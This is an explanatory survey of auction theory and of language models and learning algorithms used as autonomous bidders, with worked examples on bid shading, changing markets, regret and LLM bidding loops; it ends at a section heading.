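# Language Models as Autonomous Bidders in Changing, Competitive Auctions

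## Auctions, bidding strategy and changing markets

An auction is a way of buying or selling in which bids decide who gets the item and at what price, under rules that everyone knows beforehand. Governments auction radio spectrum and bonds, power exchanges use auctions to match generators with buyers, and websites use them to sell advertising space, typically with one auction for each ad a visitor sees. Software has placed bids for people for years, and researchers have recently begun using large language models (LLMs) to bid. These are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and reply to written prompts. An LLM bidder receives a description of the auction and its history, and replies with a price. Whether that price is good depends on the auction's rules, what the bidder knows about the item, and what the other bidders are doing, which may change from round to round.

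### The main formats

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, every bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid instead. This changes the bidder's problem, as *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) explains. A bidder who values the item at 80 in a second-price auction can do no better than to bid 80, whatever the rivals do. If the best rival bid is 60, bidding either 70 or 80 wins the item for 60, so the lower bid saves nothing. If the best rival bid is 75, a bid of 70 loses an item that the bidder could have had for 75. Bidding 90 instead of 80 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between 80 and 90, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them.

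An ascending-clock auction reaches the same result through open bidding. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder stays or leaves. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to it should stay until the price reaches that value. People find this strategy easier to see than the equivalent sealed bid, according to laboratory evidence in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020).

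In a double auction, buyers compete by submitting bids and sellers by submitting asks, and the mechanism matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Suppose three buyers bid 19, 17 and 13 for one unit each, and three sellers ask 11, 14 and 16. Two units trade, because the third buyer bids less than the third seller asks. Any price from 14 to 17 is acceptable to the last matched pair, but a price above 16 would also make the third seller want to sell. A common rule sets one clearing price for all matched traders at the midpoint of the last matched bid and ask, here 15.5.

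Other double auctions run continuously. In the one built for language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), the market displays the best outstanding bid and the best outstanding ask. A new bid that reaches the ask trades immediately at the ask price. A bid that only improves on the best bid replaces it, and the exchange rejects anything lower. The theoretical benchmark for both kinds of double auction is the competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which supply equals demand and the total gain from trade is greatest. Human traders in laboratory markets come close to it surprisingly often, even when each knows only their own value or cost.

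### What the item is worth, and to whom

The argument for bidding 80 in a second-price auction assumed that the bidder knows its value and that nobody else's information could change it. Economists call this the private-value case. In the pure common-value case, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The standard example is an oil lease, where the oil is the same for every company but each company has its own imperfect geological survey.

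Common values produce the winner's curse. Say a lease is worth 60, and three companies estimate it at 50, 60 and 70. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company that overestimated most. If it pays 65, it loses 5. A careful bidder works out what the item is probably worth given that every rival's estimate was lower, and bases its bid on that smaller figure. Many real auctions combine private and common values, as when a painting has a private value to the person who will look at it and a common value at resale.

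### How far to bid below value

In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value cannot profit. To profit, it has to bid less than its value, which is called bid shading. The bidder must choose how much to shade, because a lower bid increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely.

Let the bidder value the item at 80 and face one rival, whose bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50. A bid of b, up to 50, wins with probability b/50 and then earns 80 − b. The expected profit is

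(80 − b) × b/50.

The slope of expected profit is (80 − 2b)/50, which is zero at b = 40. At that bid, the bidder wins 80% of the time and makes 40 on each win, so its expected profit is 32 per auction.

If the rival's bids move up to anywhere from 30 to 80, a bid of b in that range wins with probability (b − 30)/50, and the expected profit becomes (80 − b) × (b − 30)/50. The best bid rises to 55, which gives an expected profit of 12.5. A bidder who keeps bidding 40 wins one auction in five on average and has an expected profit of 8.

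| Bid | Rival on 0 to 50: chance of winning | Expected profit | Rival on 30 to 80: chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 32 | 20% | 8 |
| 50 | 100% | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| 55 | 100% | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |

Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020), in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, solve the general case for a rival whose bids are uniform between B0 and B1. For a value V that is not too far above the rival's range, the greatest expected profit is (V − B0)²/(4(B1 − B0)), which gives the 32 and the 12.5. The best bid lies halfway between V and B0, that is (V + B0)/2. (The paper prints a minus sign there, evidently a slip.)

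The rival in the first market was chosen to bid as it would in equilibrium. Suppose two bidders draw private values evenly from 0 to 100 and each bids half its value. Each one's bids then spread evenly over 0 to 50, and the other's best reply is to bid half its own value. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. With n such bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this benchmark for first-price auctions. A bidder with value 80 should bid 40 against one rival and 72 against nine.

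Real rivals' bids are not uniformly distributed, so advertising firms estimate the chance of winning from data. Pan and colleagues fitted their estimate to a week of bid requests, typically more than a billion, and reported that shading generally cut the price per ad to about 55% of the unshaded cost. Bidding slightly too low loses more profit than bidding slightly too high. If a bidder values the item at 80 and the rival bids 45, a bid of 46 earns 34 and a bid of 50 earns 30, but a bid of 44 earns nothing. The estimate may also become inaccurate if rivals change how they bid after the week it was fitted to.

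### Two reasons why the best bid moves

A market is non-stationary when the payoff of a given bid changes over time, as in the move from 0–50 to 30–80. The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the move, but the cause matters a good deal to a bidder who will bid again in the next round.

The change may come from outside, as when demand rises, a regulator alters a tariff or a new competitor enters. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) lists external factors and the arrival and departure of bidders among the difficulties of shading bids in online advertising. After such a change, the new best bid is 55 and stays there until something else happens. Alternatively, the rival may itself be learning, and have raised its bids because it was losing four auctions in five. A bid of 55 then responds to that increase and may well lead the rival to change its bids again.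 *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of change as reasons why the usual comparison with one best fixed policy can mislead.

Outside changes and learning by other bidders often arrive together. Between 2017 and 2020, groups of web publishers selling through the ad exchange Xandr switched from second-price to first-price auctions at different dates. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) compared them with publishers that had not yet switched. The average price per ad jumped by 25% to 70%. If every bidder had moved straight to an equilibrium amount of shading, the price would have settled at its new level immediately. Instead, after the later switches, much of the increase tended to fade over the next 30 to 60 days. A single advertiser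 therefore faced a change in the auction format, then weeks in which the other bidders were learning how to shade. The evidence for learning is indirect, since the data contain daily revenue totals and no individual bids. The size of the fade also depends on the statistical method, and one of the four switches shows no clear jump under some methods. But according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the ad exchanges all reported that bidders took time to adapt.

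A bidder's skill is also harder to judge when its rivals are learning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods who repeatedly set prices against each other. LLM agents did better than standard learning algorithms because they adapted faster. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms with full information, which can work out what every alternative price would have earned, so some of the LLM agents' apparent ability was due to their opponents adapting slowly.

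It also matters whether anyone tells the bidder about a change. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) studies a market where households trade electricity with their neighbours. The prompt states the current grid tariffs, so when they rise, the bidder sees the new numbers and has to draw the right conclusion from them. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task in a simulated marketplace called Bazaar. Halfway through, half of the customers change what they want, at different times and without notice. The LLM merchant can learn of this only from who wins each sale, with what product and at what price.

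Without an announcement, the bidder in the example has to infer the change from its results. A bid of 40 loses one round in five in the old market, so a single loss is weak evidence that the market has changed. Three losses in a row are stronger evidence, because they occur 0.8% of the time in the old market and 51% of the time in the new one. A bidder who learns only whether it won therefore needs several losing rounds before it can be fairly sure. If the auction also reveals the rival's bid, a single rival bid above 50 shows that the market has changed, and in the new market that happens in 60% of rounds. The same shock can therefore pose very different problems in two experiments that give bidders different feedback.

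### What "autonomous" means

From here on, "autonomous" describes an LLM bidder that sets its own price each round without a human approving each bid. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role, and the boundary of this definition falls between its "approver" and "observer" levels. An approver is consulted when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but has no other part in the work. The bidders in these experiments are at or near the observer level.

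Under this definition, a bidder can be autonomous even though people still choose its objective (usually "maximise your profit"), the information in its prompt and the range of permitted bids. The definition excludes some common uses of LLMs in markets. Lotfi and colleagues point out that earlier work on electricity trading mostly used LLMs to forecast prices or to shape the rewards of another learning program, which then did the bidding.

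### Measuring a bidder

Profit is the obvious measure of a bidder's performance, but it is hard to interpret alone. In the example, a perfect bidder earns 32 per auction in one market and 12.5 in the other. Profits are comparable only between bidders who faced the same values and the same rivals. When rivals adapt, bidders who start under identical conditions may still face different competition later.

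Win rate is easy to observe, but a bidder can win more auctions and earn less. Against the first rival, a bid of 50 wins every auction but earns less than a bid of 40, which loses a fifth of them. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that, among leading models, those that won the most customers often did not make the most money.

In two-sided markets, researchers usually report surplus, the gain from a trade compared with what each party could have had otherwise. Lotfi and colleagues start with a grid that sells electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys it at 10. If two neighbours trade at 14 cents, the buyer gains 6 cents and the seller gains 4. At 18 cents, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 8. The total is 10 cents either way, so total surplus shows whether trades took place, but researchers need to report the buyer's and seller's surplus separately to show who benefited.

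Allocative efficiency is the surplus that traders realised divided by the most they could have realised. It can reveal failures that prices don't show. Struski and colleagues gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers values and costs that put the competitive equilibrium at a price of $2.00 and six trades per round. In the first round with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in every role, the average price was exactly $2.00, but efficiency was only 0.47 because traders completed an average of only 2.6 trades. High efficiency, however, is poor evidence of skill, because much of it comes from the matching rule. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, describes a well-known simulation by Gode and Sunder in which traders bid at random, subject only to never trading at a loss, and still realised most of the available gains.

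Distance from equilibrium compares each bid with the theoretical one. Shah and colleagues average the absolute gaps and express the result as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid, which lets them compare formats. The measure suits a single auction among similar bidders much better than a market with erratic rivals. If the rival's values are still spread over 0 to 100 but it starts bidding 30 too much, the equilibrium bid is still 40, which now earns 8. A bidder who sensibly moves to 55 is then scored as further from equilibrium.

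Regret is the difference between what a bidder earned and what a better strategy would have earned in hindsight, so it depends on which strategy is used for comparison. Over 100 auctions in the first market followed by 100 in the second, a bidder who bids 40 throughout expects to earn 4,000.

| Comparison strategy | Expected earnings | Regret of staying at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single bid for all 200 auctions (47.5) | 4,225 | 225 |
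| 40, then 55 from the moment of the change | 4,450 | 450 |
| Just enough to beat each rival bid, known in advance | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Hu and colleagues use "static regret" for regret against the best fixed policy and "dynamic regret" for regret against the best possible reward at every step. Static regret is lenient when markets change. In this example, a bidder who switched to 55 on time would beat the best fixed policy. The hindsight maximum in the last row is a strict benchmark, because no bidder without foresight can expect more than 4,450, or 56% of it. A low percentage of that maximum therefore doesn't by itself indicate bad bidding.

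Ahmed and colleagues also use a hindsight benchmark, and divide the shortfall into sales the merchant lost but could have won at a profit and sales it won at too low a price. A buyer's shortfall can be divided the same way. In the first market, the bid of 40 earns 23 less per auction than the hindsight maximum, with 7 lost to rival bids between 40 and 50 and 16 lost by paying more than was needed to win. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the rival merchants cut their margins when they lose, so a stronger model lowers the hindsight maximum it is measured against. The paper corrects for this in a robustness check.

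Speed of recovery should be measured as the number of rounds a bidder needs after a change to reach the highest earnings now possible. Experimenters often cannot observe this, so they use a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues subtract the highest win rate before the shock from the win rate in the last ten rounds, which measures how far a merchant recovered, not how quickly. Their measure also assumes that the old win rate is still worth having. That is reasonable in Bazaar, because the shock only swaps which product features a customer cares about. The assumption would fail in the example, where a bidder that responded perfectly would go from winning 80% of auctions to winning 50% and would appear never to have recovered.

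## How rule-based and learning bidders work

How quickly a bidder recovers from a change depends on what it stores about the past. Researchers compare language models with programs that range from bidders that store nothing to bidders that store tables of millions of numbers. These programs' update rules are short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows where each program is weak and whether it could easily have been improved.

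### Random bidders and fixed rules

A random bidder ignores what happens in the auction. In the energy market of Lotfi and colleagues, it draws each bid uniformly at random from between the two grid prices, 10 and 20 cents. If a single buyer and a single seller both bid this way, they will trade in only half of all rounds. Gode and Sunder's simulation used "zero-intelligence" traders, which bid at random but never at a loss. A "zero-intelligence plus" trader also stores a profit margin, which it raises when recent trades suggest that better terms were available and lowers when it is failing to trade.

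A fixed-increment bidder, designed for ascending auctions, adds a set step to the current price and stops when the next bid would exceed its value for the item. With one item and a known value, this is close to the best strategy. It does worse when a limited budget has to cover several items, because the rule doesn't account for later sales. Ahmed and colleagues note that AucArena, an earlier benchmark for LLM bidders, used this rule for its reference opponent.

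In the Bazaar benchmark, each of the three rival merchants keeps a separate margin for every customer, starting at $3 above cost. After a sale, the merchant raises that margin by a random amount between $0.50 and $1.50. After losing a sale, it cuts the margin by $0.25 to $0.75, but never below $1. The average rise is twice the average cut, so above the $1 floor the margin tends to climb if the merchant wins more than one sale in three. About four losses in a row bring the margin from $3 to the floor. Ahmed and colleagues, who built the benchmark, made the steps unequal so that a competitor could not gain much by underbidding once.

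### An epsilon-greedy bidder, round by round

Bandit algorithms treat each permitted bid as an arm of a slot machine with an unknown average payout. The epsilon-greedy version observes only its own profit. It stores how often it has used each bid and the average profit from that bid. With probability 1 − ε it picks the bid with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks a random bid. Lotfi and colleagues use this rule with profits scaled from 0 to 1. A buyer who pays 14 cents when the grid charges 20 records 0.6, and a buyer who fails to trade records 0.

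The bidder from the earlier example values the item at 80 and faces a rival bidding between 0 and 50. Suppose it chooses among bids of 20, 40, 55 and 70, with ε = 0.2 and all averages starting at zero. The true expected profits of these bids are 24, 32, 25 and 10, so 40 is the best choice. The first six rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Bid | Rival's bid | Profit | Average for 40 | Average for 55 |
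|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 (tie, picked at random) | 31 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 (exploring) | 46 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 55 | 12 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 55 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 (exploring) | 27 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 55 | 9 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

The bidder keeps bidding 55 because of one unlucky loss in round 2. Another win at 40 would raise its average payoff from bidding 40 to 26.7 and make it switch to 40, but it explores that bid only once in 20 rounds on average. Until it wins at 40 again, it gives up an expected 7 each time it bids 55.

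Exploration still costs money after the bidder has found the best bid. With ε fixed at 0.2, it earns 32 in four-fifths of rounds and an average of 22.75 in the rest, or 30.15 overall. Many designs therefore shrink ε over time, which reduces this cost but leaves the bidder poorly prepared for a change. Another bandit algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), explores more selectively. It adds a bonus to each bid's average, with larger bonuses for bids it has seldom tried, and picks the bid with the highest total.

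### Why a long memory reacts slowly, and what to do about it

Now let the rival move to bids between 30 and 80, where 40 earns only 8 on average and 55, now the best bid, earns 12.5. Suppose the bidder has used 40 a hundred times and its stored average is 32. After m more rounds at 40, the average will be about

(100 × 32 + 8m)/(100 + m).

The average for 40 takes 42 such rounds to fall below 25, the stored average for 55. The bidder then tries 55, and that average falls too. It also returns to 20, which now never wins but still has a stored average of 24 from the old market. The bidder cannot settle on 55 until its average for 40 is below 12.5, which takes 434 rounds at 40.

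The simplest remedy is discounting. Instead of a plain average, the bidder moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (profit − old estimate).

With α = 0.1, a result loses a tenth of its weight each time the bidder repeats that bid. A sliding window also limits the influence of old results, because it averages only the most recent ones.

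| What the bidder stores for the bid of 40 | Rounds at 40 until the estimate is below 25 | Until it is below 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average including 1,000 old rounds | 412 | 4,334 |
| Average including 100 old rounds | 42 | 434 |
| Average of the last 20 results | 6 | 17 |
| Discounted estimate, α = 0.1 | 4 | 16 |

These are expected values, and individual runs would vary. Faster forgetting also makes estimates less accurate in a stable market. The discounted estimate for the bid of 40 is typically off by about 3.7 from its true value of 32, compared with 1.6 for an average of 100 rounds. The gap to the next-best bid is only 7, so the discounted bidder will sometimes choose wrongly even when nothing has changed.

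Change detection tries to avoid this by keeping a long memory until recent results suggest that the market has changed. A crude detector could erase all estimates after three losses in a row at a bid of 40. It would take about five rounds on average to react to the new market, and would raise a false alarm about once every 155 rounds in the old one. A bidder can also restart on a schedule, which requires no detector but only works well if its designer has a rough idea of how often markets change. The bidder has to keep exploring with any of these remedies, or it will learn that its old bid has become worse without finding a better one.

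Lotfi and colleagues write that learning-based methods "cannot overcome by design" the need to relearn after a change. These methods do have to relearn, but how long that takes depends heavily on how they weight past rounds, and the formula in the paper averages over all of them. Comparing the LLM with a discounted bandit, which gives more weight to recent rounds, would be a fairer test of whether an LLM adapts faster than a numerical learner.

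### Thompson sampling and EXP4

Thompson sampling explores according to how uncertain its estimates are. In Bazaar, it keeps a count of wins and a count of losses for each arm, both starting at 1. These counts define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the arm's true win rate. Each round, the algorithm draws one random value from every arm's distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and adds 1 to that arm's win or loss count, depending on the result. After eight wins and two losses, an arm's counts are 9 and 3, which gives an estimated win rate of 75%. An untried arm's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so it will be higher than the first arm's draw a quarter of the time.

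A Bazaar merchant can offer 125 product configurations at six margins, so a bandit algorithm that treated every combination as a separate option, or arm, would have 750 arms. Ahmed and colleagues reduce these to 21 by having the algorithm choose each part of the offer separately. It picks one of five levels for each of three product features, and a margin of $1, $2, $4, $6, $8 or $12. They run versions that learn about each customer separately, each type of customer, or all customers together.

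This baseline counts wins rather than dollars, so a sale at a $1 margin counts as much as one at $12, and the rule favours the lowest margin. It earned only $1.17 per sale in the benchmark. It also never discounts old results, so an arm with 25 wins and 5 losses needs 20 more losses in a row before its estimated win rate falls to 50%. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as adapting naturally after a shock.

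EXP4 is meant for settings in which an opponent may choose the payoffs. The original algorithm keeps a weight for each of several "experts", which recommend arms. The version that Ahmed and colleagues print puts the weights directly on the arms, which is the simpler algorithm usually called EXP3. All K weights start at 1. The probability of picking an arm is

(1 − γ) × (its share of total weight) + γ/K,

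so γ sets the amount of random exploration. If the arm wins, the algorithm divides the reward of 1 by the probability with which it picked that arm, which makes up for arms it seldom tries. It then multiplies the weight by exp(γ × adjusted reward/K). A loss leaves the weight as it was.

The printed formula for γ is the square root of (K ln K)/T, where T is the number of rounds. For a learner that faces one customer for 80 rounds, this gives 0.37 for the six margins and 0.32 for each product feature. After a first win, the probability of choosing the same margin again rises only from 16.7% to 20.3%. Because the algorithm makes four separate choices, about four in five offers contain at least one purely random component. EXP4 is therefore a cautious baseline for such a short game and would perform better over many thousands of rounds.

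### Q-learning in first-price and second-price auctions

Bandit algorithms estimate the immediate profit from a bid. Q-learning also includes an estimate of what will follow. For each bid it stores a number Q, and after using bid b and earning r it updates

Q(b) ← (1 − α) Q(b) + α [r + γ × (highest current Q)].

Here α is the learning rate, and γ now sets how much future profit counts. Because α is fixed, the algorithm gives older results less weight. It usually picks bids using the epsilon-greedy method.

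Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two such bidders compete for an item worth 1 to both of them. The permitted bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the bidders learned only from their own profits. The settings were α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, with random exploration starting at 2.5% of rounds and shrinking. All Q-values started unrealistically high. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* sets them at 100 in its replication. The first time a bid is tried, its Q-value falls to 99.975 if it wins with a profit of 0.50, or to 99.95 if it loses. Untried bids then have higher Q-values in both cases, so the bidder tries them all.

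Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In second-price auctions the bidders reached the equilibrium bid of 0.95. In first-price auctions the equilibrium is also 0.95, but average revenue was only 0.24.

Their explanation starts with what happens after one bidder outbids the other. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one then bids 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, while the other starts losing and tries different bids. In a first-price auction, the winner earns more by bidding only just above its rival, so the two tend to meet again at a nearby low bid. If they meet at 0.35, each earns 0.325, which is less than they earned at 0.30, so their bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment does not depend on its own bid, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

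Several further runs support this account. The low bids persisted when exploration never stopped and when the bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When bidders in both formats started at low bids and explored enough, only those in the second-price auction climbed back to 0.95. When the auction revealed the lowest bid that would have won, the bidders could update all 19 Q-values after every round. The estimate for 0.30 then fell sharply as soon as the rival bid 0.35, and first-price revenue rose close to the competitive level.

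However, the figure of 0.24 depends on the design and can't be generalized to all learning bidders in first-price auctions. The replication found that the low bids depend on the settings of the Q-values. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found almost no average effect of auction format among Q-learners with constant values. With Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a form of UCB that uses information about the situation, second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions.

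### Q-learning with a memory, in sponsored search

Q-learning can also store separate values for each situation, or state. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulates the auctions that search engines use to sell several ad slots at once. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next-highest gets the next, and each pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below for every click. The state is the combination of everyone's previous bids.

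Such tables grow very quickly. With five advertisers and 25 possible bids each, there are about 9.8 million states, and each advertiser's table has about 244 million entries. A run lasted 1.5 million rounds and updated one entry per table each round, so it could reach at most 0.6% of each table. Exploration started at 100% and faded, which gave each advertiser about 100,000 random bids. The starting values therefore mattered a good deal.

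Decarolis and colleagues tried two starting points. In the standard one, entries were random numbers around the advertiser's own value per click. In the informed one, each entry was the long-run profit the bid would earn if all rivals bid at random. They also ran the standard version ten times as long. The table compares average revenue per auction with a benchmark, the lowest-revenue equilibrium in which no advertiser would prefer the slot above at its current price.

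| Advertisers' values per click | Benchmark revenue | Standard start (runs with correct ranking) | Informed start | Standard start, 15 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1.30 (100%) | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 9.15 (98%) | 8.99 | 9.74 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 96 | 98.06 (93%) | 89.67 | 92.10 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 390 | 403.6 (80%) | 370.3 | 352.7 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 990 | 884.7 (100%) | 857.3 | 802.9 |
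| 16, 15, 14 | 43 | 52.36 (40%) | 39.63 | 41.33 |

"Correct ranking" means that advertisers with higher values got better slots. With the informed start or the longer runs, this happened every time, and revenue was below the benchmark in all six markets. Incomplete learning is therefore the best explanation for the three cases where revenue exceeded the benchmark under the standard start. Researchers who stop an experiment early could easily mistake incomplete learning for fierce competition. Decarolis and colleagues acknowledge that few advertisers could practice for 15 million rounds.

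Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the same approach to several bidders that learn together. A bidder typically observes market data and its own position, stores its strategy in the weights of a neural network, and adjusts the weights to make profitable bids more likely. In many designs, the training program has access to every bidder's actions, although each bidder later acts on its own information. Without this access, a bidder cannot tell whether its profits changed because of its own bid or because its rivals were learning. Lotfi and colleagues say these methods are hard to use among households because they need central training, heavy computation and fairly stable conditions. Advertising platforms can also train bidders offline, from logs of past auctions.

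### What a no-regret guarantee promises

Some learning algorithms are provably "no-regret", meaning that their static regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Multiplicative weights, a standard example, raises the weight of each bid according to what that bid would have earned. Its total regret grows roughly as the square root of T ln K, where T is the number of auctions and K is the number of possible bids. With 20 possible bids and values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, total regret is about 173 over 10,000 auctions, or 0.017 per auction. Over a million auctions, it falls to 0.0017 per auction.

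The guarantee holds even if rivals change their behaviour, but it only compares the bidder with a single fixed strategy. In the earlier example of 200 auctions, a no-regret algorithm only has to approach the 4,225 that the best fixed bid would have earned, not the 4,450 from switching bids at the right time. Swap regret, a stricter measure, tests whether the bidder would have gained by replacing every instance of one bid with another, such as every 40 with 45, while keeping its other bids the same.

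If every bidder in a first-price auction has low swap regret, the seller's revenue cannot stay as low as it did with Q-learners. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) considers bids in steps of 1/k between 0 and 1, and proves that average revenue comes within about 1/k + ε of the second-highest value after at most on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. The previous bound on the number of rounds grew faster than any power of k. For steps of 0.05, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, and ε = 0.1, the new bound is 320 million rounds, ignoring constant factors, though the paper reports faster learning in its simulations. The algorithms the paper analyses see their rivals' past bids, which is much more information than whether they won or lost.

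Simpler algorithms can reach a similar result. In online gradient ascent, a bidder stores a probability for each bid and after every round shifts probability towards the bids that would have earned more. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, assumed that values are fixed and that both values and bids are whole numbers. If the two bidders with the highest values use this method, and no other bidder bids above their own value, average revenue is eventually no more than 2 below the second-highest value. If the top values are 100 and 80, the seller receives at least 78 on average in the long run. The result concerns averages over time, so individual bids may keep changing. Earlier proofs for simple no-regret algorithms needed extra conditions, such as three bidders tied for the highest value.

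A no-regret bidder may still be easy to exploit. Multiplicative weights relies on accumulated past profits, so a seller who knows this can make high bids profitable early and charge for them later. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a seller can use such tactics to take a bidder's entire gain. In Zhao's remedy, the bidder divides its possible values into consecutive bands, each with its own bid. For example, it might bid 0 for the lowest 30% of values, 0.5 for the next 50% and 1 for the rest. The algorithm then adjusts the size of each band according to how a small change would affect profit.

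If every bidder does this with any no-regret algorithm, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best one-off auction only by an amount that shrinks to zero. This holds even if the seller changes the format every round. The proof assumes that the bidders' values are independent, that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning, that bidding zero costs nothing, and that all bids become public after each round. A win-or-loss learner in a sealed-bid market would not see all of those bids.

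### When budgets make joint success impossible

Advertisers usually have a budget or a target return on their spending, so their bidding software has to spread purchases over many auctions. A common method is pacing, in which the software bids each item's value times a stored multiplier. If the budget allows 5 per auction, the software lowers the multiplier when recent spending has averaged 8 and raises it when spending has averaged 3. A single pacing bidder can achieve low regret when items and competing bids come from a stable distribution.

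That guarantee does not extend to a market where everyone is pacing. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) proved in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that no efficient method can ensure, in every market, that all bidders have low regret and stay close to their budget or return targets. For any such method, there are markets in which at least one bidder's regret or overspending grows in proportion to the number of auctions.

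The assumptions are quite specific:

- The auctions are second-price, and each item's values come from the same distribution, independently of earlier items. Different bidders' values for one item may be correlated.
- Bidders choose their multipliers before seeing their values, and they all have either budgets or return targets.
- The number of auctions is at most a polynomial in the number of bidders. With exponentially many, the bidders would have time to find an equilibrium by brute force.
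- Problems called PPAD-hard, which include computing a Nash equilibrium, have no efficient solution. Computer scientists widely believe this but have not proved it.

The proof first shows that, in suitably smooth markets, a bidder whose multiplier keeps moving must have high regret. So if everyone had low regret, all multipliers would be nearly constant, and an observer could read an approximate equilibrium from the auction history. But finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so no efficient bidding method can reliably keep everyone's regret low. The theorem covers every efficient procedure, including coordinating the multipliers centrally or having language models choose them.

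The theorem covers worst cases but does not establish how common they are. Yang and colleagues give a simple example with three bidders. Each item has one high-value bidder, who wins, and one low-value bidder, who sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and has to bid lower. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids higher, which makes bidder 1 pay more and bid lower. In simulations with two common kinds of pacing algorithm, the multipliers kept cycling and every bidder's regret kept growing.

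This does not contradict the positive results for first-price auctions, because those bidders had no budgets or return targets. Guarantees are also possible for bidders as a group. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when all budget-limited bidders use a gradient-based form of pacing, they receive at least half of the maximum total value, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget.

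## How a language model produces a bid, and how close it comes to theory

The bidders described so far adjust stored numbers, such as average profits, weights or a multiplier. A prompted language model instead reads a description of the auction, writes out some reasoning and names a price. This gives it a head start over a bandit algorithm, which has to find out by trial that bidding full value in a first-price auction earns nothing. It can also introduce a new kind of error, by applying a rule of thumb from its training that does not suit the auction.

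### From prompt to bid

The sealed-bid experiments of Shah and colleagues use the basic loop. Software draws a value for each bidder and writes a separate prompt for each. The prompt contains the bidder's name, such as "Bidder Andy", a list of its rivals, the rules, its value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The model writes a plan of up to 100 words and then a bid, each between its own pair of markers. A short program extracts the bid and enters it in the auction. The software then works out the winner, the price and the profit.

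After each round of a repeated auction, the software adds the results to the next prompt. This transcript lists the bidder's past values, bids, wins, prices and profits, along with everyone else's bids. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change between rounds, so the model can learn from earlier rounds only through the transcript.

The bidder in the earlier example values the item at 80 and has just lost three times in a row with bids of 40. An epsilon-greedy bidder with 100 old rounds in its average needs about 42 rounds at 40 before it switches to 55. A language model can read the three losses and raise its bid immediately. But nothing in the software computes an average or tests for a change, so the model has to identify the losses, assess whether they were bad luck and choose a new bid while writing one answer.

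A model's reasoning matters for the bid that follows. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, collected nearly 22,000 plans from four models. When a plan for a sealed second-price auction named a dollar amount, the model almost always bid that amount, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so most mistakes were already in the plan. About 40% of the plans for these auctions were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value. Thousands of bids therefore provide much less independent evidence than thousands of human decisions would.

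The loop can also fail when the reasoning is sound. In Shah and colleagues' ascending-clock auctions, the software prompts the bidder at every price to stay or leave. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced the correct strategy at the start but never completed the step-by-step answers, so the experiment recorded no clock bids from it.

### Plans and notes in AucArena

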